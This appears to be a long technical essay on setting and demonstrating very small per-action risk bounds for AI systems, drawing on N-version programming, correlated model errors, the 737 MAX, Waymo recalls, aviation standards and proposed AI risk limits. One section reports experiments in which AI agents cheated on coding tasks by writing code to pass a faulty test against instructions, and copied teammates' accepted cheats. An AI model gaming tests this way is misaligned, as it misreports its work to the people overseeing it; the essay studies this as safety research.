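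The programs were short, from 327 to 1,004 lines, and all solved the same problem. Most of the students had little professional experience. Knight and Leveson concluded that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of the method attacked the study, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

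The result matters for certified systems because a certificate that multiplies failure rates relies on the failures being independent, and separate development did not make them independent here. Developers also can't easily measure the remaining dependence. If two programs each fail once in a million runs, confirming that they fail together only once in a trillion would take trillions of runs. Butler and Finelli conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for extremely reliable software.

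### Errors that language models share

Separate AI models have more in common than those students' programs did, because developers train them on overlapping text using similar methods. As one might expect, two recent studies found that the models' mistakes overlap.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both get a multiple-choice question wrong. With four options, models that choose among the three wrong answers at random would agree a third of the time. The study found that errors were substantially correlated. The correlation was higher between models from the same developer or with the same base architecture, and also between more accurate models. A developer who picks the two best models for redundancy may therefore be picking two that make the same mistakes.

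This measure is most relevant to voting, where wrong models can outvote a right one only if they give the same wrong answer. It does not show how often both models are wrong, which is what matters for two monitors that each have to spot a dangerous request. A request that both miss gets through, whatever their reasons for missing it. According to the study, a less worrying possible explanation for some of the agreement is that certain wrong answers are closer to the truth than others.

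*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations between pairs of models' errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82 and averaged 0.77. Removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data barely changed the result. For human forecasters, the study cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

With correlations that high, a second opinion adds little. If three forecasters are equally accurate and each pair's errors have correlation ρ, averaging their forecasts multiplies the variance of the error by (1 + 2ρ)/3. At ρ = 0.77, the variance falls by only 15%. At ρ = 0.2, a typical figure for people, it falls by 53%, and with independent errors it would fall by 67%.

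Some of this correlation would exist even between excellent forecasters. If three of them give an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, all three are wrong in the same direction, though none made a mistake. The human figures include this effect too, but they come from other research, where the questions may have been easier or harder, so the gap between people and models is uncertain.

Neither study measured rare safety failures. Models that make the same common mistakes might differ on the one input in a billion that gets past a filter, or they might agree even more there. A safety case that multiplies the miss rates of several models therefore needs evidence that their misses are independent for the failures it covers.

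### Cheating that spreads between agents

The studies of shared errors tested models that could not see each other's work. Vaid, at Harvard Business School, studied models that could, in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent was a new session of one of six commercial models.

Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass, so an agent could pass every test only by cheating. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests and told agents that could not complete the task to stop and explain why.

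When agents running the model gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a shared record of their teammates' earlier code. When the record contained a cheat marked "accepted", 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% when the record contained only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them in the record still cheated. A safeguard that catches almost every violation can therefore still let the behaviour spread if it leaves the rejected work where other agents can read it.

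Vaid tested how far cheating could spread from one agent by building 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. Every network had one planted cheater, 64 planted honest agents and 191 agents that were free to choose. The record did not show whether a submission had been accepted. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first of two problems, the share of cheaters rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds.

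Some agents cheated without copying. The planted cheater had only six neighbours, about 3% of the 191 agents, so most of those who cheated in the first round had not seen anyone cheat. A separate experiment suggests that they cheated because they saw others fail the faulty test. When agents saw six honest teammates fail it, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. The faulty test was an outside trigger that affected every agent, and copying then added to its effect.

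The effect depended heavily on the model and the task, and 14 of the 17 experiments used only gpt-5.6-luna. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. On the second network problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated. Warnings from honest agents also kept cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%.

For a certified system, the main lesson is that a measured bound may not hold under conditions other than those in which it was measured. A rate measured on agents working alone would have been far too low for the same agents in a team, with the same model and the same rule against cheating. A proof that covers every possible input would not have this problem, because a teammate's code is part of the input. But cheating on a programming test is much less serious than a catastrophe, and 4% is far higher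 than one in a billion. The experiments show that one agent's violation can make another's much more likely, but not whether this happens with violations that start out extremely rare.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX was certified with a design flaw in software called MCAS, which was on every aircraft of that model. MCAS pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In October 2018 a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed.

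In December 2018 the FAA estimated that if the fleet kept flying without a fix, more than 15 fatal crashes would kill over 2,900 people during its 30-year life, or about one crash every two years, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. The estimate assumed an eventual fleet of 4,800 aircraft and already allowed for an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to respond.

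The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a software fix, which the FAA expected by July 2019. The magazine Aerospace America reported that the head of the FAA later defended this decision because the directive had seemed sufficient.

The FAA's figures help explain why waiting may have looked acceptable. If all 4,800 aircraft flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one per 9,600 aircraft-years. About 400 aircraft flying for the seven months until the fix would total about 230 aircraft-years, which gives a 2.4% chance of a crash. If the fleet averaged only half its final size over the 30 years, the rate per aircraft would double and the chance would be nearly 5%. The risk before the fix was therefore a few per cent, even though the expected number of crashes over the life of the fleet was plainly unacceptable. A risk of a few per cent may still have been too high for a known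 and fatal flaw.

A second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019, less than five months after the first. Boeing had delivered nearly 150 more aircraft in that time, for a total of 387. The fleet accumulated roughly 130 aircraft-years between the two crashes. At the FAA's rate, the chance of a crash in that period was about 1.4%, or 2.7% with the smaller average fleet. One crash can't prove an estimate wrong, but this one is much easier to explain if the true rate was higher.

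There was already reason to doubt the FAA's assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to respond correctly when MCAS activated by mistake. In a 2012 simulator test, one of Boeing's own pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond and had called the result catastrophic. The House Transportation Committee found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA about the test. If one pilot in ten would fail, the same calculation would give about 150 crashes instead of 15.

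The pilots were in effect the second safeguard, and their failures also had a common cause. Boeing had kept MCAS out of the pilots' manual and the training for the new model, so crews around the world were unprepared in the same way. An average of one in 100 might have reflected differences in skill between pilots, but it could not account for a weakness they all shared because of Boeing's training.

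### One software release in 3,067 cars

Driverless cars are a milder example: every vehicle had the flaw, but it harmed nobody. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, covers cars that stopped for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The fault came from a combination of old and new software. Waymo's cars had long included a feature that made them move if they were blocking a bus or another priority vehicle. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it. Neither part had caused this problem alone, so the old feature's safety record did not cover the combination.

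Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September and recorded the first incident on 22 September. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, and Waymo estimated that all of them had the defect. Between 25 September and 14 November, the company received 12 traffic citations for the behaviour. There were no collisions.

That is about one citation every four days for the fleet. If all 3,067 cars drove every day, a single car would receive one about every 36 years. A trial with ten cars would probably have run for years without a citation, although every car would have had the flaw from the first day. The real rate of violations was higher, since the first known incident led to no citation.

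Waymo's engineers found the cause in October. On 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule, and between 5 and 17 November it updated the software on every affected vehicle. The defect had also reached the whole fleet through a software release.

### One repair for every copy, or several designs

The ability to repair every copy is the strongest argument for using the same software throughout a fleet. A developer who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them, whereas human drivers who make similar mistakes each have to learn separately. For example, on 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car drove into floodwater on a road with a 40 mph speed limit. That same day, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo restricted where and when its 3,791 driverless vehicles could operate while it worked on a permanent solution.

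A repair can also be incomplete. Waymo restricted freeway driving after the construction-zone incidents in Phoenix in April 2026, then lifted the restrictions once it had improved how the cars dealt with freeway closures. Those changes did not cover every form of the problem, and in May the seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, and by 29 June it had updated all its driverless cars with software that was better at recognising construction zones. A faulty update would also reach every copy, which is a good reason to install updates in stages, as Waymo did with the school-bus correction.

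Fast correction can outweigh the danger of a shared flaw when the harm can be repaired. Like releasing in stages, it helps much less with a catastrophe that nobody can undo. It also depends on people still being able to change the copies.

The alternative is to use several designs, and the benefit depends on how the operator arranges them. Imagine that each design has a one-in-1,000 chance of a flaw that would eventually make all its copies fail, and that flaws in different designs are independent:

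| Arrangement | Designs to certify | Chance of any harm | Chance that every copy causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| One design in every copy | 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Half the copies use each of two designs | 2 | 0.2% | 0.0001% |
| Every copy uses both, and harm requires both to fail | 2 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |

Splitting the fleet makes it very unlikely that every copy fails together, which matters if half a fleet can keep a hospital or a power grid running. But it doubles the chance that some copies will cause harm, so it is the wrong choice when a single failure would be a catastrophe. Using the two designs to check each other looks better on every measure, but it relies on the designs failing independently, which the 27 student programs did not do. If 2% of flaws were shared, as the β estimated from those programs would suggest, the last row would rise from 0.0001% to about 0.002%, which is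 still about 50 times lower than for a single design.

Using several designs also makes certification harder, because each design needs its own proof or tests and gathers only part of the fleet's operating experience. A developer with the resources to examine one design thoroughly might examine two badly, and the resulting increase in q could cancel the benefit of the second design.

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that writing N versions of a program used to cost about N times as much as writing one, and that people are experimenting with the method again now that language models write programs cheaply. But cheaper code doesn't make it easier to show that each version is safe. The versions may also be less diverse than their number suggests if they all come from one model, or from several models with similar errors.

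## What bound per action would be small enough

The bound a system needs depends on R, the largest total risk that those responsible will allow over a stated period. If each of N episodes in that period has a risk of at most p, the union bound limits the total risk to Np, so keeping p at or below R/N keeps the total within R. Dividing R/N by the number of actions in an episode gives the bound per action.

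Suppose people accept a 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years from a system that runs a billion episodes a day. Ten years contain 3.65 trillion episodes, so the probability p of catastrophe per episode must be at most 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵, or one in 365 trillion. If each episode contains 20 actions, the bound per action is 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁶.

If the episodes were assumed to be independent, the product formula would allow a p only 0.5% larger. If harms came in clusters, a much larger p could meet the same total bound, but the developer would need evidence of the clustering.

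### Three deployments

The required bound depends heavily on how much people use the system. Waymo's driverless taxis made more than half a million trips a week in November 2026 and covered about 6 million miles, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

Chat assistants run far more often. ChatGPT's users sent 18 billion messages a week in July 2025, or about 26 per weekly user, according to an OpenAI paper that the software company Panto cites. By November 2026 ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users (ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026)). If they write as often as users did in 2025, they send about 4.4 billion messages a day, or about a billion conversations at four or five messages each.

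Consider a small deployment of highly capable agents, in which a developer gives its best system only to 1,000 employees. According to Anthropic, people who use the programming agent Claude Code spend an average of 20 hours a week with it. Suppose each employee also uses the developer's system for 20 hours a week, each hour counts as one episode, and the agent takes 200 actions an hour.

With R at 1% over ten years and constant use, the three deployments need these bounds:

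| Deployment | Episodes in ten years | Highest p per episode | Highest bound per smaller unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless fleet | 260 million trips | 3.8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.2 × 10⁻¹² per mile |
| Chat assistant | 3.65 trillion conversations | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 6 × 10⁻¹⁶ per message |
| 1,000 capable agents | 10.4 million hours | 9.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.8 × 10⁻¹² per action |

The chat assistant needs a bound per episode about 350,000 times as strict as the agents do. But the agents may need a smaller R, because an agent that can run a laboratory or a company's computer network could do much more damage in an hour than a chatbot could in a conversation.

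The same R does not suit every harm either. Waymo estimates that a typical human driver covering 5.4 million miles in Atlanta would be involved in about 1.2 crashes with serious or fatal injuries. At that rate, human drivers would have almost 700 such crashes over the fleet's ten-year mileage. Allowing only a 1% chance of even one would hold the fleet to a standard about 70,000 times as strict as human driving. A limit on the expected number makes more sense for ordinary crashes, while the 1% total is better suited to harms such as a software fault that kills many people at once.

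If use grows, the bound per action has to be smaller. ChatGPT gained 200 million weekly users in two months, according to ClawBeat. If a service's use doubled every year, its exposure over ten years would equal 1,023 years at the first year's volume, and p would have to be about 100 times smaller than the value in the table.

### Leaving room for doubt

These bounds assume that the guarantee is certainly right. If it has a shared flaw with probability q, the aggregate risk is at most q + Np, as the discussion of doubt about the guarantee showed. To keep this sum within R, p must be at most (R − q)/N. For the chat assistant, the bounds become:

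| Chance that the guarantee is flawed (q) | Highest p per conversation |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.1% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.5% | 1.4 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| 0.9% | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| 1% or more | none is small enough |

If q is larger than R, the system may still be safe enough, but no bound per action can show that it is. The developer then needs other evidence, such as a second safety argument that doesn't share the first one's assumptions, or evidence that a flaw would rarely lead to catastrophe. For example, if a separate safeguard would stop 99% of the catastrophes a flaw could cause, a 5% chance of a flaw would add only 0.05% to the total risk.

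Updates make this harder. Suppose the developer reserves half of the 1% for flaws and releases an update every week. Over ten years, that 0.5% is split across 520 updates, so each can have only about a one-in-100,000 chance of introducing a dangerous flaw.

### How aviation arrived at one in a billion

The best-known bound of this size is aviation's guideline of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour. It applies to each catastrophic failure condition, meaning a type of airplane system failure that would kill several people. An appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* explains where the number came from.

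In the 1960s, British regulators preparing safety standards for the supersonic airliner Concorde estimated that the probability of a severe accident was about one in a million per flight hour, and that hazards in the airplane's systems caused roughly 10% of these accidents. They therefore limited the total probability of all catastrophic failure conditions to 10⁻⁷ per flight hour.

Analysing every hazard to show that the sum stayed below this limit was too burdensome, so the regulators assumed that an airplane had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions. They divided the limit equally among them, which gave each condition a maximum probability of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA adopted this approach in 1982.

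MathPages' *Normalized Average Probability* gives another account of the number's purpose, based on a draft of the FAA's guidance. The number was meant to keep the chance of a given system failure causing a catastrophic accident below 1% in 10 million flight hours, which also works out at 10⁻⁹ per hour.

Both accounts can be checked against the FAA's rule that nobody should expect a catastrophic failure condition to occur in the whole operating life of an airplane type. Suppose all the airplanes of a type fly 100 million hours in total, and the failures are independent:

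| | One condition at the limit | A hundred conditions at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Expected catastrophic failures | 0.1 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one | 9.5% | 99.995% |

An expected number of 0.1 arguably fits the rule, but ten does not. Because the FAA applies the rule to each failure condition separately, an airplane type could meet every guideline and still be likely to have several crashes. The FAA also accepts a calculated probability up to three times the guideline, which would raise the expected numbers to 0.3 and 30.

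The FAA states that its figures "do not represent FAA accident-rate goals or expectations". It has kept them because experience in service has been acceptable, which it attributes to using the figures together with engineering judgment and fail-safe design. Under the fail-safe principle, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and the FAA normally makes no exception for a failure with a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹. The calculation is also not enough if experience suggests that the failure can happen.

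The fail-safe principle would rule out relying on one AI model as the only barrier against a catastrophe, even if that model had an excellent bound. The number itself is harder to apply to AI. A service with 100 million operating hours a day accumulates as many hours in one day as the airplane type does in its lifetime. The British regulators could also start from a known accident rate, but there is no such record for AI catastrophes.

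### Proposed totals for AI

The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the most specific proposal for an acceptable total. In *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025), he reasons that if we accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a nuclear meltdown per year, the acceptable chance of human extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. A podcast summary by Shortform also gives a limit of one in 100 million a year.

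Russell adds that current AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous, which implies a risk of about 0.1% a year. That is low compared with some AI company heads' estimates. The same article reports that Sundar Pichai of Google put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity at 10% and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put it at 25%. The article gives no time period, but even 10% spread over a century is about 0.1% a year.

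The comparison with nuclear power does not determine what the bound should be. Russell starts from an annual meltdown risk of one in ten million, but the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, says that US nuclear plants must show a risk below one in a million. How much stricter the limit for extinction should be is also a judgment. Russell makes it 10 to 100 times as strict as his figure for a meltdown, although extinction would kill far more than 100 times as many people as a meltdown would.

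Some regulators tighten their limits much faster as the number of deaths rises. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes a Dutch nuclear rule that allows a yearly probability of 10⁻⁵/N² for an accident that kills 10 × N people. The limit is one in 100,000 for ten deaths and one in a billion for a thousand. Extending the rule to 8 billion deaths, which its designers surely did not intend, would give a limit of about 1.6 × 10⁻²³ a year.

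Limits on individual risk are much looser. Koessler and colleagues report that many regulators let an activity expose any one person to a one-in-a-million chance of death each year. A one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would just meet that limit, because it exposes each person to exactly that risk. Individual limits are the same whether deaths are scattered or everyone dies at once, which is why many regulators have separate limits for accidents that kill groups of people.

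For a system that runs a billion episodes a day, these rules would require very different bounds:

| Basis for the limit on extinction | Highest chance per year | Highest p per episode |
|---|---|---|
| 1% over ten years | about 10⁻³ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Common limit on individual risk | 10⁻⁶ | 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| Russell's proposal | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ to 2.7 × 10⁻²¹ |
| Dutch nuclear rule, extended | 1.6 × 10⁻²³ | 4 × 10⁻³⁵ |

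With any of the last three limits, doubt about the guarantee matters far more than p. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg considered one in 1,000 a reasonable estimate of the chance that a simple calculation is wrong. That is 100,000 times the higher of Russell's two limits, so a certificate could meet that limit only with strong evidence that an error in it would almost never lead to extinction.

Other industries' limits on risk vary widely, even for smaller disasters. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly probability of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion. They suggest that AI may need its own cost-benefit analysis, because other industries may not offer comparable benefits.

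Larger benefits would justify a looser limit, but they are hard to measure. Maritime regulators have used aviation revenue to estimate how much benefit society requires in return for a given risk of death, but revenue would leave out much of the value of a scientific discovery made with AI. Such an analysis also has to put a value on human lives and future generations. Many of the people who bear the risk may get little of the benefit.

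### Laws and company policies without a number

Current rules for advanced AI mostly leave the acceptable total undefined. According to Koessler and colleagues, the EU's AI Act requires measures against the systemic risks of general-purpose models to be proportionate to the risks' severity and probability. It also requires the remaining risk from high-risk systems to be "acceptable". Neither requirement gives a value for R.

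At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds above which severe risks would be intolerable. They could define these by level of risk or by what a model can do. Most company policies use capability thresholds, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If a model can give substantial help with a cyberattack, for example, the company must add certain safeguards. Such a threshold doesn't set a limit on the probability of a catastrophe once the safeguards are in place, so we have no limit to divide by N.

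*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) calls for a maximum risk in each area, ideally stated as a probability and a severity. It scored one company's policy at 4% on setting a risk tolerance. The company had said it would not tolerate certain risks of "severe harm" but had not defined the term.

Regulatory proposals often have the same gap. Under the Future of Life Institute's plan, systems that are strong in two of autonomy, generality and intelligence would need an approved assessment that keeps the risk of major harm "below authorized levels". The plan does not specify those levels. Systems strong in all three would need a formal proof that they meet requirements such as controllability.

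The gap exists partly because people disagree about who should choose. Caputo, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Tiers*, call this an important political question that governments have so far left to the companies. They suggest studying the risks people already accept or surveying those affected. Russell told NDTV that governments should set an acceptable level for each type of consequence. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, write that it is still unclear which specific thresholds would be appropriate.

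People also disagree about how much a numerical risk limit would help. *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* proposes setting the acceptable risk first and deriving capability thresholds and safeguards from it. It argues that otherwise the thresholds look arbitrary and outsiders have no reasoning to challenge. Koessler and colleagues agree that risk limits should help set capability thresholds, but they advise against using them as a strict rule until risk estimates improve. A strict limit would also reward companies for producing low estimates.

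That is a good argument against using a calculated total as the only test of whether a company may release a system, but a weaker argument against stating R at all. Without a stated limit, a company can decide after seeing the estimate that the risk is acceptable, as Koessler and colleagues also warn.

Current risk estimates are far above all the proposed limits. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged each of 24 risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes even with practical safeguards. The risks include inequality and environmental harm, so "catastrophic" covers much more than extinction. If the 24 risks were independent and each had a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 71%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) observes that almost nobody would tolerate a one-in-ten risk of catastrophe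 from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. That rules out the highest figures as acceptable limits but leaves a very wide range below them.

### Dividing a risk budget

Once someone has chosen R, they can divide it as a risk budget among hazards, copies, actions or periods. If the shares add up to no more than R, the union bound guarantees that the total risk is no more than R.

Dividing a total risk limit into equal shares is simple, but it can rule out a system that meets the total. US regulators of rocket launches used to set separate limits of 30 in a million for explosive debris, toxic release and blast. They then replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for the three combined, as Koessler and colleagues report. A launch with a risk of 60 in a million from toxic release and 10 in a million from each of the others would have failed the old test but would pass the new one,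 because its total risk is 80 in a million.

Dividing the risk budget unequally can also save money. Suppose each tenfold reduction in probability costs a developer $9 million for one hazard and $1 million for another, however low the probability already is. The cheapest way to meet a given total risk is to divide the risk budget in proportion to these costs, with 90% for the first hazard and 10% for the second. Compared with equal shares, the developer spends about $2.3 million less on the first hazard and $0.7 million more on the second.

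The same idea applies to actions. An equal split gives an agent the same allowance for reading a file as for deleting a database. Research that the software company Cosmic summarises found that only 0.8% of agents' actions appeared to be irreversible. For the 1,000 capable agents, with 200 actions an hour, that is 1.6 irreversible actions an hour. If irreversible actions get half the budget, the risk allowed for each rises about 60 times, from 4.8 × 10⁻¹² to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the allowance for every other action halves. The developer must still give the other actions a share, because a series of reversible steps can lead to an irreversible result.

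Dividing the budget over time requires an end date. If a regulator renews a 1% limit every ten years, the risk over a century can reach almost 10%. Shares that shrink over time, like the guardrail's thresholds, would not need an end date, but they would soon become too small to use.

### Limits on exposure

If a developer cannot make p small enough, it can reduce N instead. The largest N allowed is (R − q)/p. With p at one in a billion, R at 1% and no doubt about the guarantee (q = 0), this is 10 million episodes. The chat assistant would reach that limit in about 14 minutes, while the 1,000 agents would take more than nine years.

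The limit can apply to only part of the service. Suppose that a catastrophe is possible only when the assistant can use a certain tool, and the operator allows that tool in one conversation in 1,000. Only those conversations then count towards N, and their bound rises from 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ to 2.7 × 10⁻¹². This assumes that the other conversations cannot cause the catastrophe, and the chance that this assumption is wrong adds to q.

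A cap on exposure has little effect on a flaw that causes harm almost immediately. It helps with rarer flaws, for the same reasons a staged release does. It also deprives users of whatever benefit the extra episodes would have brought, so companies are reluctant to accept a low cap.

### Several developers and one total

Most company policies cover only one developer's systems, but Caputo and colleagues point out that society accepts the risk from all companies together. If ten developers each keep their risk at or below 1% over ten years, the total could reach 10%. To keep the total at 1%, the developers would need to divide that 1% among themselves.

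A regulator could give each developer a share of the budget in proportion to its number of episodes. The bound per episode would then be the same for everyone, R divided by the industry's total number of episodes. But each developer's bound would tighten whenever a competitor grew, so the regulator would have to revise the bounds or hold back part of the budget for growth and new companies. Equal shares per company would avoid this but give a large developer a reason to split into several smaller ones.

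Aviation has not fully solved the problem of small risks adding up. The FAA says "extremely improbable" was meant to describe a failure so rare that nobody expects it on any transport airplane covered by the standard. In practice, each applicant has to show this only for its own airplane type. If ten types each had 0.1 expected failures of the same kind, each could pass, although the expected total would be one.

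Many AI companies measure only marginal risk, which is the increase over a baseline such as the risk from models already available. If a rule lets each release raise the risk of catastrophe by at most 0.1 percentage points, 50 releases could raise it by five points without any company breaking the rule. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns of this "boiling frog" dynamic and notes that companies use different baselines, including human performance, their own previous models and competitors' models.

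A European transport principle has a similar weakness. It requires a new system to be at least as safe as the state of the art, which limits the risk from each system but not the number of systems.

Counting competitors' future models in the baseline would be worse still. Koessler and colleagues warn that each company might then behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. Limits on marginal risk can still help decide whether one release increases risk, but someone also has to track the total risk.

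### When every slice looks negligible

Any risk looks negligible when divided finely enough. A 1% chance of catastrophe over ten years is about one in 9 million per hour and one in 365 trillion per episode of the chat assistant. This is a problem for de minimis rules, which let people ignore any risk below a fixed probability, such as one in a million.

The practical case for ignoring risks below a probability cut-off is that nobody can analyse every remote possibility and still get anything done. But if a developer applied a one-in-a-million cut-off to each episode, it could ignore a risk that caused up to 1,000 harms a day in a service with a billion daily episodes.

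A defender of the rule could argue that it should apply only to the total risk from a decision. The operator decides whether to run the service, not whether to hold each conversation, so the relevant figure is the risk from the whole service. This stops the operator from dividing the risk by conversation, but it doesn't settle what counts as one decision. A company could release 100 slightly different models and treat each as a separate choice. At the other extreme, the combined risk of everything people do is never negligible, so a rule that applied only to that total would not allow anyone to ignore any risk.

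The FAA partly addresses this problem by adding up the probabilities of the different ways a failure condition could arise. In one example from its guidance, seven combinations of faults lead to the same catastrophic condition. Their total probability is about 0.9 in a billion per flight hour, which is within the guideline of one in a billion, although three of them fail other tests. A manufacturer therefore can't claim a separate allowance for each combination. But it might still gain by describing one failure condition as several, because the FAA doesn't check the sum over all conditions against the original total of 10⁻⁷.

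Another reply is to drop the cut-off and ask whether each reduction in risk is worth its cost. How finely the risk is sliced then makes no difference, because slicing divides the cost and the benefit by the same number. Suppose an improvement costs $1 billion over ten years and lowers the chat assistant's risk by 10⁻¹⁵ per episode. Over all 3.65 trillion episodes, it costs about $0.0003 per episode and lowers the chance of catastrophe by a total of 0.37 percentage points. Whether calculated per episode or in total, the improvement is worthwhile if preventing a catastrophe is worth more than about $270 billion.

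British safety regulators use a version of this test. Koessler and colleagues explain that risks above a certain level are unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce them. Below that level, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Regulators also set a lower cut-off, below which they consider a risk "broadly acceptable", but for nuclear power it applies to a whole plant over a year rather than to a single operation.

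At one harm per billion conversations, a user has little reason to worry about harms that affect only the person in the conversation, because their share of the risk is tiny. But any conversation anywhere could cause a catastrophe that affects everyone, so each person faces the total risk from all conversations, even if they never use the system.

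## Whether such small rates can be measured

The bounds worked out above range from about one in a billion per episode to far below one in a trillion. The most direct way to show that a system meets such a bound is to run it many times and count the harms.

### What a test without failures shows

If a system's true rate of harm is p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without causing harm is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) when p is small. This chance is about 5% when np is 3, so a system with a rate above 3/n would get through without causing harm less than 5% of the time. A run of n trials without harm therefore gives an upper limit on the rate of 3/n at 95% confidence, or 4.6/n at 99% confidence. To show at 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in a billion, a developer needs about three billion trials without a single harm.

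Drug regulators use the same rule for side effects that no patient had in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the resulting upper limit can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The 95% also describes the test, not any particular system that passes it, so if most of the systems developers submit are above the limit, more than 5% of those that pass may be above it too.

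Dalrymple and colleagues write that if a self-driving car covers a million miles safely without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. This is right only in a weak sense. If every failure rate was equally likely beforehand, there is a 63% chance that the true rate is below one in a million. A car that fails once per million miles on average has a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of passing the test, and a car that fails twice as often has a 14% chance. At 95% confidence, a million safe miles shows only that the rate is at most one failure in 333,000 miles. Showing that it is below one in a million would take three million safe miles.

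Human drivers kill someone roughly once per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car kills about as rarely would take 275 million miles without a death, according to a calculation by the research institute RAND cited in Strigini's *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo's fleet, at 6 million miles a week, would need 46 weeks, and its software and the road conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

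If the acceptable total risk over a system's N lifetime episodes is R, the allowed rate is R/N per episode, and by the same rule, demonstrating it takes 3N/R trials without harm. With R at 1%, that is 300 times the system's lifetime use. For a ten-year deployment, the driverless fleet, the chat assistant and the 1,000 capable agents described earlier would each need testing equal to 3,000 years of their own use, even though their per-episode bounds are very different.

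Language models are easier to test than cars in one respect, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once. Three billion conversations are three days' traffic for a service that handles a billion a day. If each conversation cost one cent to produce and grade, the test would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford. Testing the chat assistant's bound of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁵ would take about a quadrillion conversations and cost about $11 trillion.

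Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made similar calculations for aircraft. If a flight computer is allowed a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight, 10,000 copies running in real time would take 114 years on average to produce one failure. A system that receives only one input a day needs far fewer test inputs to meet the same requirement. If each test took a tenth of a second, a single copy would take 1.3 years on average to produce its first failure. Butler and Finelli add that someone must also check whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

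Only an automatic grader could check billions of conversations for harm, and its mistakes limit what the test can show. If no harm is detected in n trials, the 95% upper limit on the rate of harm is about 3/n with a perfect grader and 3.3/n with one that detects 90% of harms, a difference that hardly matters. But if the grader never detects some kind of harm, no number of trials can put an upper limit on the rate of that kind.

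### The argument about ultra-high reliability

Long before language models, software engineers debated whether such small failure rates could be measured. Littlewood and Strigini gave the standard statement of the problem in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). They considered an assessor who knows only that a program has run for t hours without failing. In their model, the chance that it runs for another s hours without failing is t/(t + s). This chance is one half when s equals t, so the assessor needs a billion hours of failure-free operation as evidence for an even chance of a billion more.

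An assessor who already has strong reasons to trust a program can claim higher reliability than the test alone supports, but most of the confidence then comes from those reasons. Littlewood and Strigini calculated that someone who wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but can test it for only a thousand, must practically believe it is that reliable before the test begins.

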